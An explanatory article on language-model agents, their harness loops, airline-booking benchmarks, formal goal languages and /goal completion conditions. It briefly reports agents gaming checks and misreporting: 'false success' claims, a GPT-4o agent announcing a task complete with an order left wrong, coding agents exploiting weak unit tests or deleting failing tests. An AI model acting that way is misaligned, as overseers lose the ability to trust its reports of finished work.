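# Language-model agents that take goals in ordinary language and check their own work

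## What these agents are and how they work

A language-model agent is a computer system that takes a goal in ordinary language and works toward it on its own. It is built around a large language model, a program trained to continue text. Ordinary software carries out the actions the model writes, such as running a command, searching a database or sending a message, and returns the result to the model as more text. The model uses the result to generate the next action, and this repeats until its output indicates that the goal has been met. Businesses use such agents mainly to write software and to deal with customers.

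Most of the trouble comes from the agent's judgement of whether its work is done. When a chatbot answers badly, the user can read the bad answer. But when an agent stops too early or does the wrong work, it still reports that it has finished, and the database doesn't match the report. The person who set the goal usually sees only the report, so it matters how far they can rely on it.

An *agent* is a language model run in a loop, in which it chooses actions and sees their results until it stops or the harness stops it. The *harness* is the ordinary software around the model that passes it text, carries out its tool calls and enforces limits. The *trajectory* is the full record of one run's messages, tool calls and results. The *environment state* is what is true in the system the agent acts on, such as the rows of a booking database, regardless of what the agent reports. Anthropic's *Demystifying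 evals for AI agents* makes nearly the same distinctions and adds that evaluating an agent means evaluating the model and harness together. The same model may therefore score differently with a different harness.

### A traveller wants to fly on Saturday

Suppose a traveller writes to an airline's agent: "Move my Friday flight to Saturday and refund any difference." *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) tests agents in a similar setting, a simulated airline with 500 users, 300 flights and 2,000 reservations. The agent gets a written policy and thirteen tools, six of which change the database, and a second language model plays the customer.

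Flight HAT001 in the flight table, from Philadelphia to LaGuardia in New York, fits the request well. It costs $189 in economy on Friday 17 May 2024 and $186 on Saturday 18 May. A traveller who paid the Friday price should end up with a reservation for the Saturday flight and a $3 refund.

The policy adds conditions that the traveller never mentioned. The agent must obtain the user's ID and the reservation number, list the details of the change, get an explicit yes, and ask which gift card or credit card should receive the refund. It must also refuse if the ticket is basic economy, because the airline does not change flights on those tickets. The booking software does not enforce this rule, which appears only in the text that the model reads. When Yao and colleagues removed the policy from the prompt of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, its success rate on the airline tasks fell from 33.2%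 to 10.8%.

### One run, step by step

Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes the mechanics for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. An airline agent can work the same way.

The harness first assembles a prompt, which is all the text the model receives. The prompt contains the standing instructions (here, the airline's policy), a description of each tool with the arguments it takes, and the traveller's sentence. The model generates new text from this prompt, and the harness checks that text for either a request to call a tool or a message for the user.

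The model's first output will probably be a message asking for the user ID and reservation number, since it has neither. In Codex, a message ends the turn and returns control to the person, whether it reports a result or asks a question. The traveller supplies the ID and number, and the harness adds the reply to the end of the prompt.

The model now writes a tool call, a short piece of structured text that names a tool, `get_reservation_details`, and gives the reservation number as its argument. The model only writes the call. The harness recognises the format, runs the matching function, and appends the output to the prompt. The output is a record showing an economy cabin, flight HAT001, the date 2024-05-17 and a price of 189. The harness then sends the whole prompt to the model again, unchanged except for the record added at the end. Another call, `search_direct_flight`, returns Saturday's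 flights with their seats and prices. The model writes out the proposed change and asks the traveller for confirmation and a payment card, and the traveller gives both.

The model changes the reservation by calling `update_reservation_flights`. The harness runs the function, which rewrites the reservation's row and returns the updated record as text. That record is now at the end of the model's long prompt, and the model continues the text by telling the user that their flight is on Saturday and $3 will go back to their card. Because this output is a message with no tool call, the harness ends the loop.

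The model carries nothing over from one call to the next except what is in the prompt, so it has to reread the earlier text each time. This rereading costs money. Yao and colleagues found that a GPT-4o agent cost $0.38 per task on τ-bench's retail tasks, and that input text accounted for 95.9% of this. The context window, the maximum amount of text a model can handle in one call, also limits how much it can reread. Bolin explains that when a Codex conversation grows past a set length, the harness replaces the history with a shorter version. After that, the model no longer sees the full trajectory, and it may report that a task is done based on a condensed account of its earlier work.

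### What "done" is tied to

The harness stops when the model's output has the form of a message, and nothing in the loop compares that message with the database. It would also stop if the update had returned an error or if the model had never requested the update. In Anthropic's example, an agent may say that it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database.

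The agent can't see that database directly either. It has only the text that its tools return. When the record comes back with Saturday's date, the agent's message matches the database row because the model had good evidence in its prompt and based the message on it. This is often enough, but the model must have retrieved the right evidence and read all of it.

One of the retail runs that Yao and colleagues print shows how this goes wrong. The simulated customer had mistyped her address, and her hidden instructions were to get it corrected on every order. In conversation she pointed only to the order with a jigsaw puzzle in it, so one can have some sympathy for the agent. Still, the GPT-4o agent opened both of her orders, and both records showed 443 Maple Drive, as did her profile. When she gave the right number, 445, it corrected the profile and the jigsaw order, told her truthfully that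 it had done so, and went on to swap the puzzle for an easier one. The other order kept the wrong address. The agent closed by announcing that the exchange was complete and wishing her a great day. (A blunter failure, in which the agent claims completion while the environment state shows failure, goes by the name of *false success*.)

Someone therefore has to write a check that compares the agent's message with the actual reservation. For the airline, this could be a few lines in the harness that reread the reservation after the agent's last message and hold the message back unless the reservation shows the Saturday flight. Such a check covers only what its author thought to include. This one would catch an update that never happened, but it would miss a basic economy ticket that the agent had moved against the policy, because the booking function accepts the forbidden change and the reservation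 would show Saturday.

### From ReAct to the current agents

The loop predates the products now built on it. In *ReAct*, Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022) had Google's PaLM-540B model interleave actions and thoughts. Actions went to an outside system, which returned an observation. Thoughts were free text that changed nothing outside the model but were added to the prompt, where they could help it plan or track progress. For question answering, the outside system was a small Wikipedia interface with the actions `search`, `lookup` and `finish`. Using `finish` submitted an answer and closed the task, so the model already determined when the task ended.

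On FEVER, a set of claims to check against Wikipedia, ReAct reached 60.9% accuracy, compared with 56.3% for reasoning without actions and 58.9% for actions without reasoning. But on HotpotQA, whose questions draw on several articles, it scored 27.4%, slightly below the 29.4% for reasoning alone. Yao and colleagues also noticed a failure specific to ReAct, in which the model sometimes got stuck repeating the same thought and action.

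*On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) argues that interleaving reasoning with actions does not explain ReAct's performance. On sequential tasks such as the text game AlfWorld, it attributes the performance to worked examples in the prompt that closely resembled the test problems, and it reports that trivial changes to the examples, such as synonyms, could upset the results. This is a serious objection to ReAct as a way of writing prompts, but it is less damaging to the idea that reasoning helps an agent act. In the τ-bench experiments, Yao and colleagues gave text-format agents no worked examples, and the agents still did better with written reasoning than without it. This is not an independent check, since Shunyu Yao is first author of both the ReAct and τ-bench papers. Although ReAct's loop has lasted, its text format did worse in these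 experiments than models with built-in support for tool calls, and giving those models a separate "think" tool gained nothing.

Toran Bruce Richards, a video game developer, brought the loop to the public when he released AutoGPT on 30 March 2023. A user typed in a name, a role and an objective in ordinary language, and the program used OpenAI's GPT-4 to split the objective into subtasks and work through them without further prompting. It quickly reached the top of the trending list on GitHub, the code-sharing site. But users found that it repeated subtasks, sometimes endlessly, and that its errors compounded because it relied on its own feedback. By mid-2026, the main coding agents had a `/goal` command that kept them running until a stated condition held, as OpenAI's *Using Goals in Codex* and Anthropic's *Keep Claude working toward a goal* describe.

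### Measuring success, and measuring predictions of success

To find out whether agents really finish what they say they finish, researchers need a verdict that does not come from the agent. Benchmarks supply one through an *official evaluator*, a check that the benchmark's authors run on the final state and that the agent does not see. The τ-bench evaluator multiplies two parts, each of them 0 or 1:

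r = r_action × r_output

The first part is 1 if the final database is identical to the single correct outcome the authors worked out beforehand. The second is 1 if the agent's messages contain all the information the customer needed. If the traveller asks how much the refund is, and the agent moves the flight and refunds the $3 but never states the amount, the score is 1 × 0 = 0, a failure.

Official evaluators make mistakes too. The τ-bench check would pass an agent that moved the flight without first getting the yes that the policy demands, a weakness that Yao and colleagues acknowledge. It has also failed runs unfairly: when they went through 40 failed retail runs by hand, they traced four to typos or ambiguities in their own instructions, which they then fixed. Anthropic reports a stranger case from τ²-bench, the successor test. Its model Claude Opus 4.5 "failed" a flight-booking task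 by discovering a loophole in the policy that gave the customer a better result. (Whether the airline would have been equally pleased is another question.)

The *base rate* is the share of runs that succeed, before any check is applied. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) reports results for fourteen models in one harness on 50 τ-bench airline tasks. Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded on 54.0% of them, or 27 tasks, and DeepSeek R1 on 10.0%, or 5. Newer models have since replaced both. The share of accepted runs that are successful depends on the base rate as well as on the check. Suppose a check accepts 90% of successful runs and 20% of failed ones. In 100 runs at a base rate of 10%, it would accept 9 of the 10 successes and 18 of the 90 failures, so only a third of the accepted runs would be successful. At a base rate of 54%, the same check would accept about 49 successes and 9 failures, so roughly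 84% of the accepted runs would be successful.

A base rate is also an average, so it can hide large differences between tasks. GPT-4o succeeded on 61.2% of τ-bench's retail tasks. If it had had that same chance on every task, it would have passed all eight of eight attempts about 2% of the time (0.612^8 ≈ 0.02). Yao and colleagues measured a little under 25%. The agent must have been reliable on some tasks and rarely successful on others, and a score that distinguished the two in advance would be useful.

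*AUROC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures how well a score separates successes from failures. It is the chance that the score ranks a random success above a random failure, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.0. Suppose an agent attaches a probability of success to each of five runs. The three that succeed get 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, and the two that fail get 0.7 and 0.3. Pairing each success with each failure makes six pairs. The success has the higher score in every pair except the one that compares 0.6 with 0.7, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

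AUROC depends only on the order of the stated probabilities. Halving all five leaves it at 0.83, although the agent then gives every run less than an even chance, including the three that succeeded. *Calibration* is the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. If an agent states 80% on twenty airline requests, sixteen should succeed; if only ten do, it is overconfident by 30 percentage points. A well-calibrated agent can still fail to rank its runs usefully. An agent that succeeds on 54% of its tasks and states 54% every time is perfectly calibrated, but every pair ties, so its AUROC is 0.5. A supervisor with time to review ten runs out of fifty can't use those probabilities to choose which ten.

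## Goals in ordinary language and goals in formal language

Measuring AUROC and calibration requires a verdict on whether each run met its goal, so the goal must be precise enough to test. Computer scientists wrote formal goals of this kind for decades before language models existed. A formal goal comes with a procedure for deciding whether a run meets it. Goals in ordinary language lack such a procedure, which causes much of the difficulty with agents that check their own work.

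### Four formal notations

STRIPS, a planning system from 1971, describes the world as a set of propositions, each true or false. An action has preconditions, which must hold before it can run, and effects, which are the propositions it makes true or false. A goal is a set of propositions that must all hold at the end. The Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL) is a standard syntax for writing these descriptions in two files. The domain file contains the general rules, and the problem file contains the objects, the initial state and the goal. A program called a planner then searches for a sequence of actions that leads from the initial state to the goal.

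Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *LLM+P*, give a small example with five blocks in a single tower. From the top down, the blocks are b5, b3, b4, b2 and b1. The goal is

`(and (on b1 b2) (on b3 b5) (on b4 b1))`

A program can test a state against this goal by looking up three facts. To test a plan, it must also replay the actions and check each one's preconditions. For example, the fourth step of GPT-4's plan for the puzzle puts b2 on b5, but the second step has already put b3 there, and a block can carry only one other block. A program that ignored this error would find all three goal facts true at the end. A plan checker such as VAL, which the survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) describes, would reject the plan at step four. *PDDLCoder* (2026) likewise counts a plan as a success only if every action could be applied and the final state satisfies the goal.

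A goal of this kind concerns only the last state, but some requirements concern the order of events. Under the airline's policy, for example, the traveller must explicitly say yes before any change. Linear temporal logic (LTL) can express such requirements because its formulas are true or false of a whole run, treated as an endless sequence of states. `F a` is true if `a` holds at some point, `G a` if `a` holds at every point, and `a U b` if `a` holds until `b` does. The airline's rule can be written as `(!update) U yes`, where `!` means "not".

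To decide whether a run satisfies a formula, software can convert the formula into an automaton, a simple machine that reads the run one state at a time. The automaton for the policy's rule begins in a waiting state. A yes moves it to an accepting state, where it remains, and an update before the yes moves it to a rejecting state. *End-to-End Abstraction-Based Control with LLM-Enhanced NL-to-LTL Translation* (Bayat, Ozay and colleagues, 2026) explains that every LTL formula has an automaton that accepts exactly the runs satisfying it. LTL formulas describe infinite runs, but an airline run that ends can be treated as if its last state repeated forever.

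Because LTL is exact, it is easy to write a formula that means something slightly different from what was intended. `F saturday` is true of a run in which the agent moves the flight to Saturday and then moves it back. `F G saturday` excludes that run, because it requires the flight to stay on Saturday from some point on. `(!update) U yes` is false if the traveller never replies, even when the agent changes nothing, because the standard definition of `U` requires the second event to happen eventually.

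A *reward function* assigns a number to what happens in a run, and a learning algorithm adjusts the agent to collect as much reward as it can. Checking a run means computing this number, but the number alone may not be enough to tell whether the agent met the goal. The τ-bench score is easy to interpret because it can only be 0 or 1. Suppose the airline instead awards half a point for the Saturday flight and half for the refund. If the agent omits the refund, the run scores 0.5, which is better than doing nothing, but someone still has to decide what score counts as meeting the goal.

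Programmers most often use a *unit test*, a short program that runs a piece of code on a chosen input and compares the result with the expected one. A test of a function called `fare_difference` might supply 189 and 186 and require 3. The test checks only that input, so a function that always returned 3 would also pass. Agents that write code sometimes exploit such gaps.

### A program that tests its goals against its beliefs

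In these notations, the test is usually outside the agent. The programming language GOAL, which de Boer, Hindriks and colleagues introduced in *Agent Programming with Declarative Goals*, includes the test in the agent. GOAL represents a goal as a logical statement describing a state to reach (a "goal-to-be"), whereas earlier agent languages represented it as a series of actions to carry out (a "goal-to-do").

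A GOAL agent keeps two databases of such statements, a belief base Σ and a goal base Γ. De Boer and colleagues illustrate this with a shopping agent whose goal is to have bought two philosophy books. One of its rules is that if the agent believes a book is in its cart, and having bought that book is a goal, it may pay. After each action the program updates the beliefs and deletes every goal that now follows from them:

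Γ_new = Γ \ {ψ ∈ Γ : Σ_new ⊨ ψ}

Here Σ_new ⊨ ψ means that the new beliefs logically entail the goal ψ. So by default, the agent drops a goal if and only if it believes the goal has been achieved. If it has bought only one of the books, "both books bought" doesn't follow from its beliefs, so the goal stays in the goal base and the program can't count one book as near enough.

In GOAL, having two goals does not imply having the single goal of achieving them together. An agent may have the goals of being at home and being at the movies, and can achieve them at different times. If an airline's agent held "flight on Saturday" and "refund paid" as separate goals, it could achieve the first, drop it, and then lose the Saturday seat while arranging the refund. A single goal joined by "and" would stay in the goal base until both parts were true at the same time.

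This test requires no interpretation, but it checks the goal only against the agent's beliefs. The original GOAL language defines an action by how it changes those beliefs. Suppose paying adds the belief "book bought", but the shop declines the card. The belief entails the goal, so the program deletes the goal even though the customer has no book. Even a purely logical agent can therefore wrongly treat a goal as achieved. Later versions of GOAL added rules for updating beliefs from the agent's perceptions, which helps to the extent that those perceptions are accurate.

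### The airline request as a formula

Let r be the traveller's reservation, and assume it contains one flight. Let s be the state of the booking database before the agent starts and s′ the state when it has finished. One way to write "Move my Friday flight to Saturday and refund any difference" is:

- date(r, s′) = 18 May 2024
- refund(r, s′) = fare(r, s) − fare(r, s′)
- for every other reservation q, row(q, s′) = row(q, s)

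All three lines must hold. The fares in τ-bench's flight table make the required refund 189 − 186 = 3 dollars. The last line requires comparing the other 1,999 reservations, which software can do easily. A PDDL goal describes only the final state, so an author using PDDL would also have to copy the old fare and the old rows into the problem file as fixed facts.

Writing the formula forces its author to make choices that the traveller never made:

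| Words in the request | What they left open | What the formula settles |
|---|---|---|
| "my Friday flight" | Which reservation, if the traveller has several | The one reservation r |
| "to Saturday" | Which Saturday, and at what time | 18 May, at any time |
| "refund" | Cash, card or travel credit | Only the amount |
| "any difference" | Whether to start from the fare paid or today's fare, and what to do if Saturday costs more | The fare paid; if Saturday costs more, the refund is negative |
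| (nothing) | Whether the agent may alter other bookings | It may not |

In the entry on a more expensive Saturday flight, a negative refund means a charge. If that flight cost $250, the formula would require the airline to take $61 from the traveller. The traveller might accept that, but didn't give permission for it in their sentence.

The formula also omits the route, which is a worse gap, because a Saturday flight from Philadelphia to Boston would satisfy it if the refund was right. The author needs to add a line requiring the airports to stay the same, and probably another for the cabin. A human clerk would not have needed to be told. But the omission is at least visible, and once someone has added the line, the program checks it on every run.

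### Where the interpretation happens

The test for a formal goal doesn't depend on the agent. If a language model and a clerk leave the booking database in the same state, comparing it with the goal gives the same result for both. A goal in ordinary language has to be interpreted before anyone can test it, and in a language-model agent, the model doing the work often also interprets the goal.

Suppose the traveller has two reservations with a Friday flight and the model picks the wrong one. It moves that flight to Saturday, pays the refund, and then checks whether the Friday flight is now on Saturday. The check passes because it relies on the same misreading, and every tool result in the prompt supports the result. Passing the check is therefore no evidence that the traveller got what they wanted.

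A formula containing the correct reservation number would catch this mistake. But if the model wrote the formula from its own misreading, the formula would contain the wrong number and the test would pass. Formalising a goal separates the testing from the agent, but it does not determine who interprets the goal.

Ordinary language lets the traveller state the goal in a few seconds, without learning to program, and rely on knowledge that they share with the reader. *Translating Natural Language to Planning Goals with Large-Language Models* (2023) gives the example of asking a robot to "make a tomato sandwich". The request leaves out slicing the tomato and putting it between two slices of bread, steps that almost nobody would think to mention.

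A goal in ordinary language can also cover cases that nobody listed. If the only Saturday departure leaves at 11:55 p.m. and lands on Sunday, it satisfies the airline formula, but a sensible reader would check with the traveller first. Fixed outcomes can also be too strict. For example, the τ²-bench evaluator failed Claude Opus 4.5 for finding the customer a better deal. But the flexibility of ordinary language is useful only when the model handles the unlisted cases as the traveller would have.

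### Dijkstra's objection

The Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra thought that instructing machines in ordinary language was a mistake. His short note *On the foolishness of "natural language programming"* (1979, EWD667) answers people who blamed formal symbols for the difficulty of programming. Dijkstra thought the symbols made the work manageable. Operations on a formal text need to satisfy only a few simple rules to be legitimate, which makes such texts "an amazingly effective tool for ruling out all sorts of nonsense". He pointed out that when high-level programming languages replaced machine code, many silly mistakes began to produce an error message instead of a wrong answer. He argued that we can easily say things in our native languages that are nonsense without being obviously so.

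Dijkstra also argued that communicating across an interface takes work, so an interface doesn't just divide a fixed amount of work between person and machine. A move to ordinary language could therefore give both more to do. He guessed that if computers had accepted only people's native languages from the start, computer science would have consisted mainly of the struggle to get from those languages to a usable formal system.

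The essay *Dijkstra would've (incorrectly) HATED vibe-coding* defends programming by describing the desired program to a language model. It agrees with Dijkstra about compilers and operating systems, but argues that most applications start without a clear notion of correctness. Managers write specifications in ordinary language anyway, programmers build something, and the two groups adjust it until they find it acceptable.

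This is a fair account of how people build new software, and it applies to part of the airline request too. The traveller may discover that they care about the departure time only when they see the options. But the process depends on people who look at each version and object to it. If an agent works unattended and judges its own result, nobody is there to object. Formal language hasn't disappeared from the process either. The managers' specification ends up as code, and the traveller's sentence ends up as a call to `update_reservation_flights` with a reservation number and a date. This is not far from what Dijkstra guessed. (He allowed a few thousand years for doing it well, so it is early to mark the prediction.)

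In a Hacker News thread that lelf posted on Dijkstra's *On the foolishness of "natural language programming"* (1979), the commenter zokier observed that APL, a language built on special symbols, has seen little adoption, while the wordier Python has become hugely popular. But Python is also a formal language, and it rejects a missing bracket just as APL does. Its success shows that programmers like familiar words, which is compatible with Dijkstra's argument that programming needs formal languages.

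In a more recent thread, *Dijkstra On the foolishness of "natural language programming"*, a commenter suggested the reverse experiment: have a language model turn code into prose and see whether enough detail survives to rebuild the program. Bayat and colleagues did something similar to build a set of test sentences. They generated random LTL formulas, converted each into stiff but exact English by fixed rules, and had three language models paraphrase the results into natural English, with instructions to preserve the exact logical meaning. The team then reviewed the paraphrases that none of the tested models could translate back, and rewrote 29.3% of the paraphrases. Random formulas are stranger than most customer requests, but the result favours Dijkstra, since natural-sounding English expresses exact conditions poorly even when the writer starts from an exact version.

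Dijkstra's central claim needs a qualification. Formal symbolism rules out nonsense, as he said, but a formula can make sense and still state the wrong goal. *NeuroNL2LTL* (2026) describes a system built to translate English into LTL. Of its outputs, 93.7% were well-formed formulas, but only 27.8% had the intended meaning, so about two thirds were well-formed but stated a different goal. The notation does offer a way to find such errors, because software can decide whether two LTL formulas are true of exactly the same runs, which no program can do for two English sentences.

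### Translating sentences into formal goals

A system can combine the two. The user writes a goal in English, a language model translates it into a formal goal, and conventional software plans how to reach it. In Liu and colleagues' system, a human expert first writes the domain file. GPT-4 then receives a new problem in English, along with one example of a problem and its PDDL, and writes the problem file. The Fast Downward planner finds a plan, and GPT-4 translates it into English.

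Liu and colleagues tested this on seven kinds of robot-planning puzzle, with 20 tasks each. On block stacking, the combined system found the shortest plan for 90% of tasks. GPT-4 alone found the shortest plan for 15% and any correct plan for 30%. On crate storage, the combined system reached 85%, while GPT-4 alone found a correct plan for 25%. Both approaches scored zero on a floor-painting puzzle, and without the worked example the combined system scored zero on every puzzle. These results are for a 2023 model, but the division of labour is still instructive. The planner handled the planning, which GPT-4 did badly, and most of the remaining errors were in the translation.

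Most of those errors were faulty problem files. In the floor-painting puzzle, for example, GPT-4 left out how the tiles connect, so no plan existed and the planner returned nothing. A wrong goal is harder to notice than an error like that. *Planetarium* (2024), a benchmark for translating text into PDDL, points out that a planner can solve a problem file even when the file describes a different problem from the one in the text. According to *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, PDDL written by language models has the right meaning in only 24.8% to 34.2% of cases on this benchmark, although its syntax is usually valid.

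Newer results range from under half to almost all correct, and much of the difference comes from how much of the problem people specify before the model begins. In *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL*, Balyo, Chrpa and Youngblood (2026) gave six models from 2025 the domain file and a list of objects, and asked them to translate only the goal. Employees of their company, most of whom had not seen the domain files, wrote the 90 goals. The models got between 92% and 96% right.

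Half of those 90 goals had no correct translation, and the models were supposed to say so. Some goals involved things the domain file did not describe, such as hiding under a staircase. Others, like the airline's refund, seem to need a comparison of before and after, such as checking that a shot reduces the ammunition by one. One goal was to have "an army of 5 tanks" in a game with several kinds of tank. In early trials, the models often wrote formulas for such goals anyway. Balyo and colleagues reduced this by listing in the prompt the reasons a goal might have no translation, though each model still wrote between two and four formulas for untranslatable goals.

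Their scoring was also lenient in places. They count "Collect 40000 resources as fast as possible" as translatable, even though the models had to return only a goal clause, which can require 40,000 resources but cannot express "as fast as possible". The translation therefore omits the speed requirement.

Writing the whole problem file is harder. Rosa, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation*, had GPT-4.1 mini write the file and revise it up to twice. They accepted a file if it parsed, fitted the domain, led to a valid plan and passed review by a second call to the same model. On Planetarium problems, with one worked example in the prompt, this procedure accepted 58.3% of the files, but only 41.7% matched the reference version. On problems involving time and numbers, it accepted 73.3%, but only 6.7% matched. A file can differ from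 the reference and still be right, so these gaps overstate the errors. On another set of puzzles, the revisions reduced the share of matching files from 66.7% to 56.7%. Acceptance was also high, and matching less reliable, with the newer GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7.

Accuracy varies similarly when models translate requirements into temporal logic. In *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic through Large Language Models*, Newcomb and Ochoa (2026) took 15 requirements from real software documents and judged 450 translations by hand. On a single attempt, GPT-5.2 was right 83% of the time and Claude Opus 4.5 was right 75% of the time. Bayat and colleagues used much more complicated formulas and found that Claude Opus 4.7 translated about 68% correctly and GPT-5.5 between 63% and 67%. Accuracy fell as the formulas became more complex, but the length of the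 English sentence mattered much less.

Connecting a formula to a particular world is harder than translating its logical structure. *Verifiable Natural Language to Linear Temporal Logic Translation* (English and Walker, 2025) found that existing systems translated logical structure accurately but were poor at linking it to the objects and states of a given setting. When Bayat and colleagues replaced abstract placeholders with instructions for a vehicle moving among coloured regions, Claude Opus 4.7's success rate fell to 48%. The airline's agent faces the same problem when it has to work out which database row "my Friday flight" refers to. When the translation was correct, the rest of Bayat and colleagues' system produced a working controller for 97% of the requirements it could handle, and every one of those controllers satisfied its formula.

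### Inspecting the translation

A request is still ambiguous when it has to be translated into a formula, but someone must resolve the ambiguity in writing before the agent acts on a booking. Without a formula, the model may decide what "any difference" means partway through the run, and the traveller finds out when they read their card statement. *NL2Plan* (2024) makes this point about its PDDL output, which lets a user see how the system has interpreted the task.

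But most travellers can't read PDDL. Bayat and colleagues deal with this by turning the formula back into English and asking the user to confirm it before anything runs. Fixed rules produce this English, so the language model can't misread the request again or smooth over an earlier mistake. A model also writes an explanation, but the user confirms only the rule-based version. An airline could do the same with a plain template: "Reservation r, Philadelphia to LaGuardia, moves to Saturday 18 May. You receive $3."

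Having another model call do the inspection is less promising on present evidence. Rosa and colleagues examined 24 of their critic's verdicts by hand and agreed with 13. The critic had accepted 12 files, 9 of them faithful to the text, and rejected 12 others, 8 of which were also faithful. So 75% of the files it accepted were faithful, compared with 71% of all 24. The sample is small and the model was a cheap one from 2025, but a critic should be much more accurate than this before users rely on it instead of reading the files themselves.

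Human inspectors can also miss errors in a formula. One of Newcomb and Ochoa's requirements permits a manual override except under two named conditions, and the six models formalized it correctly only 17% of the time. A typical wrong formula required that the override be permitted if neither condition held. Translated back into English, this would look right to most people, but it doesn't forbid the override when one of the conditions holds. In an earlier note that cites a compiler based on plain English, Dijkstra warned that a reader who understands the problem but knows nothing of programming will probably be satisfied once he recognises the problem in the text.

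The same mistake is easy to make with the airline's policy. "If the ticket is not basic economy, the agent may change it" doesn't forbid changing a basic economy ticket, although it sounds like the rule. One way to find the gap is to test the formula on an example that should fail. English and Walker include sample runs in their benchmark for this purpose. If the agent changes a basic economy ticket in a sample run, the faulty formula still evaluates to true, so its author can see that the prohibition is missing before the agent deals with any travellers.

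## Writing down what counts as done

Most people who give an agent a long job will describe the result they want in English rather than as a formula. That description can still be much easier to check than the original request. A *completion condition* is the written statement of what must be true for the task to count as done. Coding agents accept one through the `/goal` command, and what makes a good condition depends largely on how that command works.

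### A condition and a model that reads it

In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the user types `/goal` followed by a condition. VentureBeat gives the example `/goal all tests in test/auth pass, and the lint step is clean`, where the lint step checks code for likely mistakes. The agent starts work at once, with the condition as its instruction. When it finishes a turn, the harness sends the condition and the conversation so far to a second, smaller model, by default one of Anthropic's Haiku models.

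According to Anthropic, this evaluator model returns one of three verdicts, each with a short reason. If the verdict is "not yet met", the agent starts another turn and uses the reason as guidance. For example, if the tests pass but the lint step reports an unused variable, the agent's next task is to remove that variable. If the verdict is "met", the harness clears the goal and records it as achieved. If the verdict is "impossible", meaning the evaluator judges that the condition can never hold, the harness clears the goal and records a failure.

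The evaluator doesn't run commands or open files. If the agent rewrites the login code and says that all tests should now pass, the evaluator has only that claim, not a test result. A careful evaluator will return "not yet met", but it can't check whether the claim is true. The agent no longer decides when its work is finished, but it still supplies all the evidence for that decision. This is why Anthropic's advice on writing conditions makes sense.

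The first piece of advice is to name a measurable end state, such as a test result, a file count or an empty queue, which the evaluator can check the same way every time. If the end state is "the login code is cleaner", the evaluator has to supply its own standard of cleanliness, which may shift because it judges again after every turn.

The condition should also state how the agent is to prove the result. For example, "npm test exits 0" names a command and the number it returns on success. The evaluator can see that result only if the agent has run the command, and naming the command makes a missing result easier to notice.

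The author can also set constraints on what must not change along the way, such as "no other test file is modified". Without one, the agent could make all the tests pass by deleting those that fail. Constraints need evidence too. If a command alters a test file without printing anything about it, the conversation may not show the change, so the author can require a list of changed files at the end.

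Finally, Anthropic suggests a limit on turns or time, such as "or stop after 20 turns". The agent starts another turn each time the evaluator answers "not yet met", so without a limit, a condition that the agent can't reach might keep it working for a long time at the user's expense. The harness does step in if the agent goes several turns without using a tool. The evaluator judges the limit from the conversation, as it does the rest of the condition. "All tests pass or stop after 20 turns" is literally true after the twentieth turn even if every test fails, so the user needs to read the evaluator's reason as well as its verdict to see which part of the condition was met.

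### Codex lets the working model decide

OpenAI released its own `/goal` command for Codex on 30 April 2026, according to *The /goal Command and the Verification Problem* (2026). The two commands look similar to the user, but in Codex the model that does the work also marks the goal complete. Sean Brownell of the software company Sprinklr told VentureBeat that the two companies had shipped the same command days apart and disagreed about who should declare a task done.

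OpenAI tries to make up for the missing second judge by requiring the model to audit each goal against concrete evidence, such as changed files, test results and benchmark output, before marking it complete. The model can start a goal and mark it complete, but only the user or the system can pause, resume or clear one. A goal that uses up its budget gets the status "budget-limited", so that it isn't mistaken for one that succeeded.

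A Codex model can open files to check them during its audit, which Claude Code's evaluator can't do. But if the model misread the condition at the start, its audit will probably repeat the mistake, whereas a fresh evaluator might read the condition differently.

Much like Anthropic, OpenAI recommends that a goal state the desired outcome, the evidence that proves it and the constraints. It also recommends stating which files and tools Codex may use, how to choose the next attempt, and when to give up and report. OpenAI's example of a weak goal is "Improve performance". The stronger version requires the p95 latency, the time within which 95% of requests finish, to fall below 120 milliseconds on a named benchmark while the correctness tests still pass. An improvement from 180 to 135 milliseconds would not meet the goal, nor would a faster result with a failing test. If the benchmark can't run,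 Codex has to report the obstacle.

Some jobs can't be fully completed, and the conditions for calling them done have to allow for that. OpenAI had Codex reproduce *Deep Hedging*, a finance paper on neural trading strategies that was published without the random seeds, training paths and saved models behind its results. Codex couldn't have met the goal "reproduce the paper" exactly, and a looser reading would have let a lookalike pass. The goal instead required a report separating reproduced results from approximate ones and from claims that couldn't be reproduced without the missing materials. Codex could meet that condition, and a reader could check the report claim by claim. However, this was OpenAI's own demonstration, and it doesn't establish how often an agent would sort results into these categories correctly.

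OpenAI's *Prompting* notes that the goal text is both the starting prompt and the completion criteria, and the same is true in Claude Code. If the text omits a requirement, the agent is therefore not told to meet it, and whoever judges the result has no reason to check for it.

### Lists and contracts for longer jobs

A single condition is too coarse for building a whole application. In an early harness that Anthropic describes, one agent split the specification into a list of tasks, and another implemented them one feature at a time. If every entry in such a list has a pass/fail flag that starts at "fail", the list also works as a completion condition, because the job is done only when every entry passes. An agent that joins halfway through can then see what is missing, even if the application already looks finished. The flags are only useful if the agent writing the code can't delete or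 reword the entries it finds difficult.

In a harness that Anthropic described in March 2026, a planner agent expands the user's request of one to four sentences into a full specification. Anthropic kept this specification general because a wrong technical detail at that stage would spread into the later work. Development then proceeds in sprints, each covering one feature. Before each sprint, a generator agent, which writes the code, proposes what to build and how to verify it. An evaluator agent reviews the proposal, and the two exchange files until they agree on a "sprint contract". In a project to build a program for making retro video games, the contract for the level editor had 27 criteria. The evaluator tested the running application against each criterion and filed a bug wherever the behaviour differed.

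Criteria this detailed make it harder for a feature to pass just because it looks like it works. In a music program that Anthropic built later, the evaluator found a record button that switched on and off without capturing any sound. That button would meet the criterion "the program has a record button" but not "pressing record and speaking produces a clip".

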